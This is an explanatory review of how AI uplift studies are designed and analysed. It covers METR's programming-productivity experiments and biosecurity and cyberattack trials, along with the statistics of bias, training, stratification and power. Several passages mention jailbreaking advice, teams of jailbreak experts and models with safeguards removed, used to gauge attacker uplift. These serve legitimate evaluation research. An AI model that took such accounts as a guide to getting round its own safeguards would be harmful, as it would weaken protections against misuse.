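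This bias depends on developers being able to predict, at least roughly, which tasks AI will speed up. In the first experiment, their forecasts were far too optimistic on average, but they ranked tasks fairly well by how much AI would help. Becker and colleagues found no slowdown on the third of tasks with the largest forecast savings, and a larger slowdown on tasks with smaller forecast savings. If developers in the second experiment judged equally well, the tasks they held back would have shown larger gains from AI than the tasks they submitted.

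Some developers may have held back tasks because doing them by hand is unpleasant, even if AI wouldn't save much time. The bias would then be smaller than in the example. METR also thinks selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias. But the missing developers include some of the most active users of AI, whose gains may matter most for forecasting.

### Problems after the coin toss

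Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that METR assigned to be done without AI, and one developer finished none of them. This has the same effect as more people dropping out of one group in a trial than the other, except that tasks are lost instead of people. It is therefore more damaging than developers holding tasks back before assignment.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks in each condition. Without AI, nine would take two hours each and one would take 12, an average of three hours. With AI, nine take two hours each and the long one takes four, an average of 2.2. AI saves 27% of the time. If the developer abandons the 12-hour task, the average without AI falls to two hours, and tasks appear to take 10% longer with AI. Adjusting for the developer's time forecasts would remove some of this error if the developer had expected that task to take longer than the others.

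Agents also made it harder to measure how long a task took. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and does something unrelated during the 40 minutes it runs. If the task would have taken an hour by hand, using the agent cuts the developer's working time by 83% but the time until the task is finished by only 17%. Either measure can be reasonable, but the results mean little if some developers report one and some the other.

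Developers also told METR that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, including how much documentation and testing they did. If they did less of this without AI, the times recorded for those tasks would understate how long work of equal quality takes. METR believes its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true effect. The selection of people and tasks likely does make the estimates too low, but timing errors could bias them in either direction, which makes the lower bound less certain.

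### What the remaining data can show

An outside analyst used METR's published data to examine how time savings varied across tasks and developers. The analyst estimated that AI saved 6% of developers' time overall, 12% on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. For the developer whom AI helped most, the estimated saving was 25%.

These differences fit METR's account of the bias, but they are not strong evidence for it. The analyst chose the one-hour cutoff after some experimentation, partly because it gave a larger difference, and didn't estimate the uncertainty.

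The analyst then assumed that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains in the data. This gave an overall saving of about 20%, which the analyst offered only as a rough guide to how much selection might matter.

Developers probably held back less than half of their tasks. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who held back some tasks, not the share of tasks held back. If 40% of developers each held back a quarter of their work, a tenth of participants' work would be missing. If AI saved 12% of the time on that missing work and 6% on the rest, the overall saving would be about 7%. If it saved 90% on the missing work, as it did for the developer who described tasks taking two hours instead of 20, the overall saving would be about 14%. These estimates still exclude everyone who declined to join. The published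 data are not enough to determine which assumption about the missing work is right.

### When people get worse without AI

Measured uplift can also grow because people have become worse at working without AI. Becker and colleagues raised the possibility that this partly explained the apparent speedup of the developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience.

Suppose a developer took 10 hours to do a task before she started using AI. Two years later, she needs 8 hours with AI but 12 without it, because she is out of practice. An experiment would measure a saving of 4 hours out of 12, or 33%, but she is saving only 2 hours out of 10, or 20%, compared with before she used AI.

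Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. A company needs the 33% to know what would happen if its AI tools failed tomorrow, while an economist needs the 20% to know how much more a developer produces than before she had AI.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that performance can fall when people lose an AI assistant. In the first experiment, 354 people worked on fraction problems. A randomly chosen group could use GPT-5 for the first 12 problems, then lost it without warning for the last three. This group solved 57% of the last three problems, compared with 73% in the group that never had AI. It also skipped 20% of them, compared with 11% in the group without AI.

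A second experiment, with 667 people, screened participants for ability and gave both groups a similar on-screen sidebar. The gap was smaller but still statistically significant, at 71% versus 77%.

These results are good evidence of a short-term effect, but they don't reliably indicate its size among professional programmers. The group without AI had just practised on 12 problems unaided, so part of the gap may reflect what they learned. The other group lost their assistant suddenly, while METR's developers had years of experience and knew in advance which tasks they had to do by hand. However, they also moved between tasks with and without AI, so some carry-over of this kind is possible.

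One developer in the second experiment compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The developer may have lost skill, or may only have strongly preferred the easier way. Lost skill makes measured uplift larger, while reluctance to work without AI makes it smaller by keeping the tasks with the largest gains out of the experiment. Both could have affected METR's estimates, and their effects may not cancel out.

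*Cyborg evals* argues that dependence on AI also undermines a common way of measuring AI models, which rates a task's difficulty by how long a person needs to do it without AI. In its example, a task that took people eight hours in 2024 now takes them 20. If researchers added new tasks timed with today's engineers to old ones timed in 2024, the new tasks would look harder than they are by the old standard, and models that completed them would look more capable. The argument is sound if engineers have become slower without AI, but the fraction experiments give no reason to expect a slowdown as large as the one in the example.

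### How METR is changing its methods

METR listed six possible approaches, none of which solves every problem. Shorter experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to work without AI for a few hours. Setting a fixed task would stop developers from holding back tasks where AI helps most, but they would no longer be working on code they know, which made the original study realistic. Assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing would remove some of the bias from developers choosing their tasks, but would probably drive away more of them, since anyone who joined would risk losing AI completely.

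METR could also test agents working alone, observe how people use AI in their normal work, or ask them how much it helps. None of these three approaches requires people to give up AI for an experiment.

METR (2026) tried the last of these, surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. METR mainly asked them how much more value they produced with AI, because speed can be misleading when AI changes what people choose to do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data display in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand. That is a tenfold gain in speed, but she might never have built the display without AI, and it may be worth only an hour or two of her time.

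A survey can include people who would refuse to work without AI, but it relies on their own estimates of how AI affects their speed. In the first experiment, developers thought AI had cut the time they spent on tasks by 20%, when AI had increased that time by 19%. Researchers can't correct later surveys by subtracting this error, since people may have become better or worse at judging AI's effect.

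METR's *Notes*, a series of preliminary research updates, includes two other attempts to estimate AI's effect on productivity without a no-AI group. In February 2026, Amy Deng used 5,305 transcripts of METR staff working with Claude Code to look for an upper limit on their productivity gains. In July, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. He argued that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. Using the period before AI as the baseline means that people who have come to depend on AI don't have to work without it. But the comparison also includes every other change at the company, and the estimate depends on how much the extra code is worth.

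The most direct response so far is an experiment in which everyone has AI. *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes comparing people who use one generation of models with people who use the next, because new data on people working without AI are so hard to collect. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes such a pilot. METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them all to speed up the same script for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. Each participant had eight hours of active working time.

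People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, making them roughly 1.8 times as fast. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't withhold the work that suited AI best. METR also counted only active human time, which consistently excluded the minutes when an agent worked alone.

The 1.8 is uplift relative to Opus 4.6 and doesn't measure how much either model helps compared with no AI. Researchers could multiply the results of successive comparisons to track progress over several generations of models. If the next model made people 1.5 times as fast as Fable 5 does, the combined gain over Opus 4.6 would be 1.8 × 1.5 = 2.7. But the errors would accumulate, and a task that suits one generation may be too easy for the next.

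Practice with a particular tool could still affect the comparison. Someone who uses Fable 5 every day may have stopped giving the detailed instructions that an older model needs, and may do worse with Opus 4.6 than its regular users once did. Part of the measured improvement would then come from a change in the user, as can also happen when people used to AI have to work without it.

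## What evaluators do to control for these factors

METR's latest pilot avoided the need for a group without AI. The earlier studies handled optional use, familiarity and refusals in quite different ways:

| Study | Use of AI | Familiarity with language models | Refusals | Left uncontrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, attack planning, 2023 | Optional | RAND suggested one experienced member per team and gave all teams a two-page introduction | Safeguards on, brief jailbreaking advice, one extra team of experts | Whether the jailbreak experts were simply better researchers |
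| OpenAI, biology with GPT-4, published 2024 | Optional | Recorded, and everyone trained | Removed for experts but not for students | Expertise and refusals varied together |
| Hong and colleagues, laboratory biology, 2025 | Optional | Everyone trained before assignment, experience self-rated | Safety classifiers off | How much and how well people used the models |
| Zhang and colleagues, computer-based biology, 2025 | Encouraged | Some participants experienced, ten people worked in both conditions | Safeguards on, several models to choose from | How far experienced participants raised the benefit |
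| Aguirre and colleagues, cyberattacks, 2025–26 | Apparently optional | Sorted by technical skill, no reported measure of AI experience | Safeguards on, refusals counted | AI experience in each skill tier |
| Becker and colleagues, programming, early 2025 | Optional on tasks that allowed AI | Recorded, short training, everyone worked in both conditions | Unlikely to matter for ordinary programming | The effect of long practice with AI tools |
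| Becker and colleagues, programming, from August 2025 | Optional on tasks that allowed AI | Everyone worked in both conditions | Unlikely to matter | Which developers and tasks entered the study |

None of these studies appears to have required people to use AI, and only OpenAI's gave some participants a version without refusals.

### Training everyone before assignment

Training helps the least experienced participants most, but it can bias a trial if only one arm gets it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that a course for the treatment arm alone may also teach some biology or chemistry, which would inflate the measured benefit of the model. Training both arms avoids this. If the course comes before assignment, participants' effort in it can't depend on which arm they are in.

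Hong and colleagues did both with their four-hour course, which took up about 2.5% of the 160 hours that each participant could spend in the course and the laboratory. The same course would make an eight-hour trial 50% longer, and half the people taking it would be in the control arm, where they couldn't use what they had learned. The course may also tempt some control participants to use a chatbot at home.

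A short course doesn't turn a novice into a skilled user. The exercises covered tools for analysing images, yet many people in the treatment arm never uploaded one. Hong and colleagues suggest stronger and more frequent training in future trials. Some of that training would have to happen after assignment. If only the treatment arm attended, the trial would measure the combined effect of access and training, which is reasonable if the researchers state it.

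### Recruiting, grouping and adjusting by experience

Researchers can also recruit people who already use language models well. These participants may have months of practice, which no course can provide. Recruiting them is expensive if they are rare. If one applicant in five is skilled enough, researchers have to screen about 750 applicants to fill a trial of 150.

Skilled users may also be better educated or more persistent than other people. The comparison between arms is still fair because both include them, but the result doesn't show what an average person would gain from the same skill. *STREAM (ChemBio)* gives the example of AI companies that test their own employees, who may be more technically sophisticated than many of the attackers a study is about.

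Filtering also requires a good measure of skill, and participants' self-ratings are a weak one. Researchers could instead ask applicants to solve a harmless, unrelated problem with a model, though they would have to design and mark the test.

Stratified assignment means sorting participants into groups, for example by experience, and randomising within each group so that both arms get nearly the same mix. Hong and colleagues stratified only by whether people came in the morning or the afternoon, to make sure there were enough workstations. Stratifying by experience requires little more than a questionnaire before assignment, but it adds little precision. In the earlier example with 12 people per arm, chance differences in experience contributed a standard error of 2.2 points to a total of about 19. Removing them reduces the total only to about 18.9, because standard errors combine as squares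 (√(19² − 2.2²) ≈ 18.9).

Stratification is more useful when researchers want separate estimates for experienced and inexperienced people, because it balances both groups across the study arms. It doesn't change the proportion of experienced people in the whole sample.

Researchers can also adjust for experience in the analysis, using a regression such as

**outcome = a + b × access + c × experience + d × (access × experience)**

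If evaluators measure experience relative to the sample average, b is the effect of access on a participant of average experience, and d is how much that effect changes with each extra unit of experience. Adjusting for experience makes the estimate of b more precise if experience predicts success. When a characteristic explains a share R² of the variation in outcomes, adjusting for it multiplies the standard error by about √(1 − R²). Adjusting for a characteristic that explains 10% of the variation cuts the standard error by only about 5%, and adjusting for one that explains half cuts it by about 29%. A good forecast of task difficulty, like the ones METR collected from its developers, will probably improve precision more than a question about chatbot use.

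Adjusting for experience is safe only if researchers record it before the treatment can affect participants' answers, and Active Site's surveys at session 5 may have come too late. Researchers should also choose the adjustment in advance, so that they can't try several and report the most striking result. If nobody in a trial has more than 50 hours of practice, even a well-planned regression can only produce a guess for someone with 500.

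### Getting people to use the assistant

Zhang and colleagues encouraged participants to use the models, and nearly all did. Encouragement takes almost no effort and brings the effect of offering a model closer to the effect of using it. Requiring use would go further, but participants could comply by asking one question and ignoring the answer.

Pressure to use AI can also lead to overuse. *STREAM (ChemBio)* reports that some evaluators have seen participants rely on the model and neglect the internet, which they were also free to use. Several developers in METR's experiment said it had led them to use AI too much. A trial that pushes people towards the assistant can therefore understate the benefit to someone who knows when to stop using it.

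Making the assistant easier to use avoids some of these problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* advises researchers to test any custom interface thoroughly before a study, because people use a tool more if it is easy and enjoyable.

Pay also affects how hard people try. An attacker may be highly motivated, so *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests combining hourly pay with bonuses for reaching milestones. But Paskov and colleagues point out that bonuses give the control arm a reason to cheat. Zhang and colleagues paid most participants in the written tasks an hourly rate with no performance bonus, and argue that these participants had little reason to use AI secretly. Without a bonus, these participants also had less reason to keep questioning a model after a poor answer.

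### Recording how people use the model

Evaluators can use logs to see who ignored the assistant, what people asked it and when they gave up. Hong and colleagues recorded the programs and windows participants had open as well as their chats. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees considered such records unusually rich for checking what happened in a trial. RAND and SecureBio's reanalysis of the Active Site trial depended on participants' notebooks and conversations. But analysing logs takes a lot of staff time, and recording participants intrudes on their privacy and may change how they behave when they know they are being watched.

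*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues that uplift studies should report this kind of description as a main result. In its pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Five had the internet, and the other five also had OpenAI's o1 model and were encouraged to use its "deep research" mode.

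Three of the five people with the model completed the three-day procedure on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, four people with the model and three without it had succeeded. Laboratory tests confirmed proinsulin in samples from three people with the model and two without it. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

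The pilot was more informative about how people used AI. In early sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which the team had expected to suit beginners. Most found it distracting and went back to text. This version also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. The o1 model largely solved that problem, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. A pass-or-fail score would not have captured these problems, each of which suggests a different way to make the assistant more or less useful.

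The Los Alamos researchers argue that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation. They recommend dividing the procedure into segments, letting participants attempt each segment even if they failed an earlier one, and recording the number and type of mistakes in each.

Dividing participants into segments and observing them are useful, but the variation between people is a reason to also use random assignment and larger samples. Without a fair comparison, an observer who sees a confused participant can't tell whether the model or the task caused the confusion. Researchers can combine the two approaches, as Active Site's trial did by testing a main outcome and tracking 22 intermediate steps.

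Their rule for sample size is also weak. They suggest making the treatment group about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure, so a 1% chance would call for 100 people. They suggest this partly because researchers want to detect uplift that occurs about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would have only a 63% chance of including at least one such case, and one case wouldn't show that the model was responsible.

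### Why adjusting for use or refusals can add bias

Researchers who have logs could add the amount of AI use to the regression, as they can with prior experience. But unlike experience, use occurs after participants are assigned to a group and is partly a result of that assignment.

In the earlier take-up example, 60% of the treatment arm used the assistant and gained 20 points. Holding use constant means comparing people who used the assistant the same amount. Nobody in the control arm used it, so they can only be compared with the 40% of the treatment arm who didn't use it either. Those participants succeeded 22.5% of the time, compared with 30% for the whole control arm, so the "adjusted" effect of access is −7.5 points. The assistant harmed nobody, but the estimate is negative because the adjustment removed everyone the assistant had helped and compared the weaker participants who remained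 with a control arm of mixed ability.

Adjusting for refusals can fail in the same way. In the earlier example of 80 people with AI access, 30% finished overall, but only 20% of those who met no refusal did. If 25% of a control arm with the same mix of people finished, the effect of access would be 5 percentage points. Dropping everyone who met a refusal would change the estimate to −5 points, because it would remove most of the persistent people from the AI arm and none from the control arm.

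Researchers can still safely use logs to find the share of each arm that used AI, which the complier formula needs.

### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Hong and colleagues blocked language models on the network and on participants' devices, and also blocked email and messaging apps. Participants could read online forums but not post on them. The two arms worked in separate rooms, and nobody was allowed to study the tasks at home.

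Controls on AI use work only where researchers can enforce them. Zhang and colleagues logged every use of a model on their own platform but acknowledge that they can't rule out use elsewhere. Blocking all AI also makes the control arm less realistic as search engines include more of it, because the trial then measures uplift over an AI-free internet that fewer and fewer people use.

The practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested scheduling the arms at different times, or recruiting people from scattered places, so that participants don't share what they learn from the models. They also proposed an amnesty at the end of the study, when people can admit to having used AI without penalty.

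An amnesty is easy to offer and probably produces more honest answers, but excluding the data of people who admit breaking the rules, as proposed, is risky. Like a per-protocol analysis, this exclusion can undo the random assignment. If struggling participants cheat most, removing them leaves stronger participants in the control arm and makes AI look less useful. It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis and use the admissions to estimate p0 in the complier formula. Researchers should also be careful about when they mention the amnesty, because people who know about it from the start may feel free to cheat.

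### Dealing with refusals and adding expert users

Using a model without refusals keeps differences in jailbreak skill from affecting the results, but it has the drawbacks seen in the developers' trials. Researchers who can't get such a model can offer jailbreaking assistance, as *STREAM (ChemBio)* suggests. Participants then don't need jailbreak skill of their own, but they still lose time to refusals, and the results depend on how skilled the helpers are.

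Helpers can also distort the comparison by giving participants too much help. In the Los Alamos pilot, experts assisted participants who were stuck, for example by helping them write another prompt without telling them the next step. The researchers therefore warn against taking the control group's high success rate as a true measure of what people can do without AI. Helpers in a jailbreaking study could cause a similar problem if they explained the science as well as how to get past a refusal.

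Evaluators can add a group of expert users to see what practised people can do, but that group needs its own control group, as RAND's team of jailbreak experts demonstrated. Experts are also hard to recruit, so these groups are often too small for evaluators to detect anything but very large effects.

Testing the model alone is a cheaper addition. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend at least three conditions: people alone, the model alone, and people with the model. Researchers can then calculate two ratios from the average scores:

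**uplift ratio = people with the model / people alone**

**synergy ratio = people with the model / whichever scores higher alone, the people or the model**

On the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, novices in Zhang and colleagues' study scored 0.104 without models and 0.413 with them, while the average model scored 0.411 alone. The novices therefore scored about four times as high with models as without them (an uplift ratio of 4.0), but about the same as the average model alone (a synergy ratio of 1.0). A synergy ratio well below 1 suggests that participants didn't get the model's best answers or didn't use them. The synergy ratio can't be calculated for hands-on laboratory tasks, because a chatbot can't attempt them alone.

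### Varying access and training separately

Measuring participants' existing experience can't show how much training would help them, because experienced users may differ from beginners in other ways. A factorial design avoids this problem by assigning access and training at random and independently of each other, which creates four groups. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deliberately varying participants' familiarity or training where possible. A trial of this kind might produce these success rates:

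| | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 30% | 30% |
| Internet and model | 38% | 50% |

Access added 8 points without training and 20 points with it. The average of the two, 14 points, is the main effect of access. The difference between them, 12 points, is the interaction, or how much training increased the benefit of access. Training made no difference to people who had only the internet, which suggests the course didn't teach them anything useful about the task itself.

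Measuring an interaction takes many more people than measuring a main effect. Suppose each group has n people and individual outcomes have variance σ², so each group's average has variance σ²/n. If M and I are average success with the model and with only the internet, and the subscripts mark people with training (1) and without it (0), then

**main effect = ½ × [(M1 − I1) + (M0 − I0)], with variance ¼ × 4σ²/n = σ²/n**

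**interaction = (M1 − I1) − (M0 − I0), with variance 4σ²/n**

The estimate of an interaction has four times the variance of the estimate of a main effect, so its standard error is twice as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need four times as many people to measure an interaction as precisely as a main effect. If the interaction is half the size of the main effect, they need 16 times as many people to have the same chance of detecting it.

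For a success-or-failure outcome, detecting a main effect of 15 percentage points with 80% power takes about 350 people in total, and detecting an interaction of 15 points takes about 1,400. With 153 people, the size of the Active Site trial, researchers could reliably detect an interaction only if it were about 45 points or larger.

Researchers who want to know only whether training improves results with a model can run a smaller trial, in which everyone gets the model and a random half are trained. Detecting a 15-point benefit takes about 350 people. This design doesn't measure uplift over the internet, and the benefit it measures equals the interaction between training and model access only if training wouldn't have helped people without a model. Researchers can also use the design to study refusals, by giving a random half of the participants a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

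### Whether the usual remedies are enough

In July and August 2025, Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 people with direct experience of uplift studies about these problems. They published the results in March 2026 and revised the paper that May. Fourteen of the interviewees worked at US institutions and one worked at an AI company, so the interviews provide little information about how companies run their trials. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, far too few to detect most interaction effects.

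The practitioners considered familiarity with language models especially important because results depend on how well people write prompts, interpret answers and combine AI with other tools. They suggested filtering participants at recruitment, stratifying them, giving them introductory training and adjusting for skill in the analysis. One practitioner added that even the same group would perform differently if retested six months later, because they would have become more familiar with the models.

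In the revised version, Paskov and colleagues rate how much language models change each problem that other randomised trials also face. They put familiarity in the middle of three categories, which is for problems that have precedents in other fields but that standard remedies do not adequately address. Only one problem, models that change during a study, is in the highest category. The researchers describe the ratings, which are their own judgement, as an aid to interpretation rather than an objective classification.

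That judgement seems too pessimistic about comparisons within a trial, where random assignment already deals with most of the problem. It is more convincing when results are applied to people outside the trial, because researchers have no agreed scale of AI skill and skill changes along with the models. An adjustment based on what counted as experience in 2025 may be of little use in 2027.

Better reporting would at least let readers see who took part. *STREAM (ChemBio)* has an appendix of provisional guidance on uplift studies, based on interviews with people who have run them. It asks researchers to disclose:

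- what AI training they gave and what experience participants already had
- which models the treatment arm could use, whether safeguards were on, and any extra tools
- how they recruited people and, if they studied "novices", how they defined the term
- what they did to prevent rule-breaking, and any notable cases of it
- which effects the study was large enough to detect.

Hong and colleagues report most of this, but there is little or nothing about participants' AI experience in Zhang and colleagues' paper or in RAND's summary of its cyberattack trial.

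This guidance is not part of the standard's 28 scored criteria, which cover tests of models alone. A company could therefore get full marks without reporting how well its participants used chatbots. The scored criteria do require evaluators to report how much refusals affected a test and how rigorously they tried to get around safeguards. Uplift studies should report the same information, along with the share of participants in each arm who used AI.

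### Worst case or typical use

Some of the disagreement about these remedies is about what a study is for. Most of the practitioners interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* thought that participants in tests of maximum capability should get AI training or already be familiar with such tools. Vaccaro and colleagues distinguish the maximum gain for a determined attacker from the average gain for a typical user. On this view, researchers measuring maximum gain should raise every participant's skill, remove refusals and encourage heavy use.

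The reason to leave participants as they are is that many real users, including some attackers, will have little skill or will give up early. The Los Alamos researchers want studies to match an explicit description of the attacker and the attacker's resources. They also want variety among participants so they can learn how different people use AI. Training everyone to the same level would hide some of those differences.

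An average over ordinary users can hide a serious risk. Suppose one person in 20 is very skilled at using a model and gains 40 points from it, while everyone else gains 3. The average gain is 0.05 × 40 + 0.95 × 3 = 4.85 points. A trial of 150 people would almost certainly fail to detect a gain that small, and its treatment arm would include only about four of the highly skilled users.

For decisions about dangerous capabilities, raising participants' skill is the better default, especially if a developer plans to release a model's weights, which it can't later recall. The result is also less likely to become outdated as ordinary users improve. But even a trial with training and no refusals doesn't measure the worst case, because a few hours of teaching can't match an attacker's months of practice with the model.

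Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm, so they recommend 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would matter for safety. They give an uplift ratio of 5 as an example, but no fixed ratio works for every task. In the Active Site trial, 55% of people without models succeeded at cell culture, so the ratio could not have exceeded about 1.8 even if everyone with models had succeeded.

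They also recommend an equivalence test when a study finds no significant effect. Researchers set a limit in advance and conclude that any effect is acceptably small only if the data rule out effects beyond it. Active Site's pooled estimate had an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That interval would roughly meet a limit of 5 but not a limit of 2, so whether the data support a claim of safety depends on how much uplift the decision-maker will accept.
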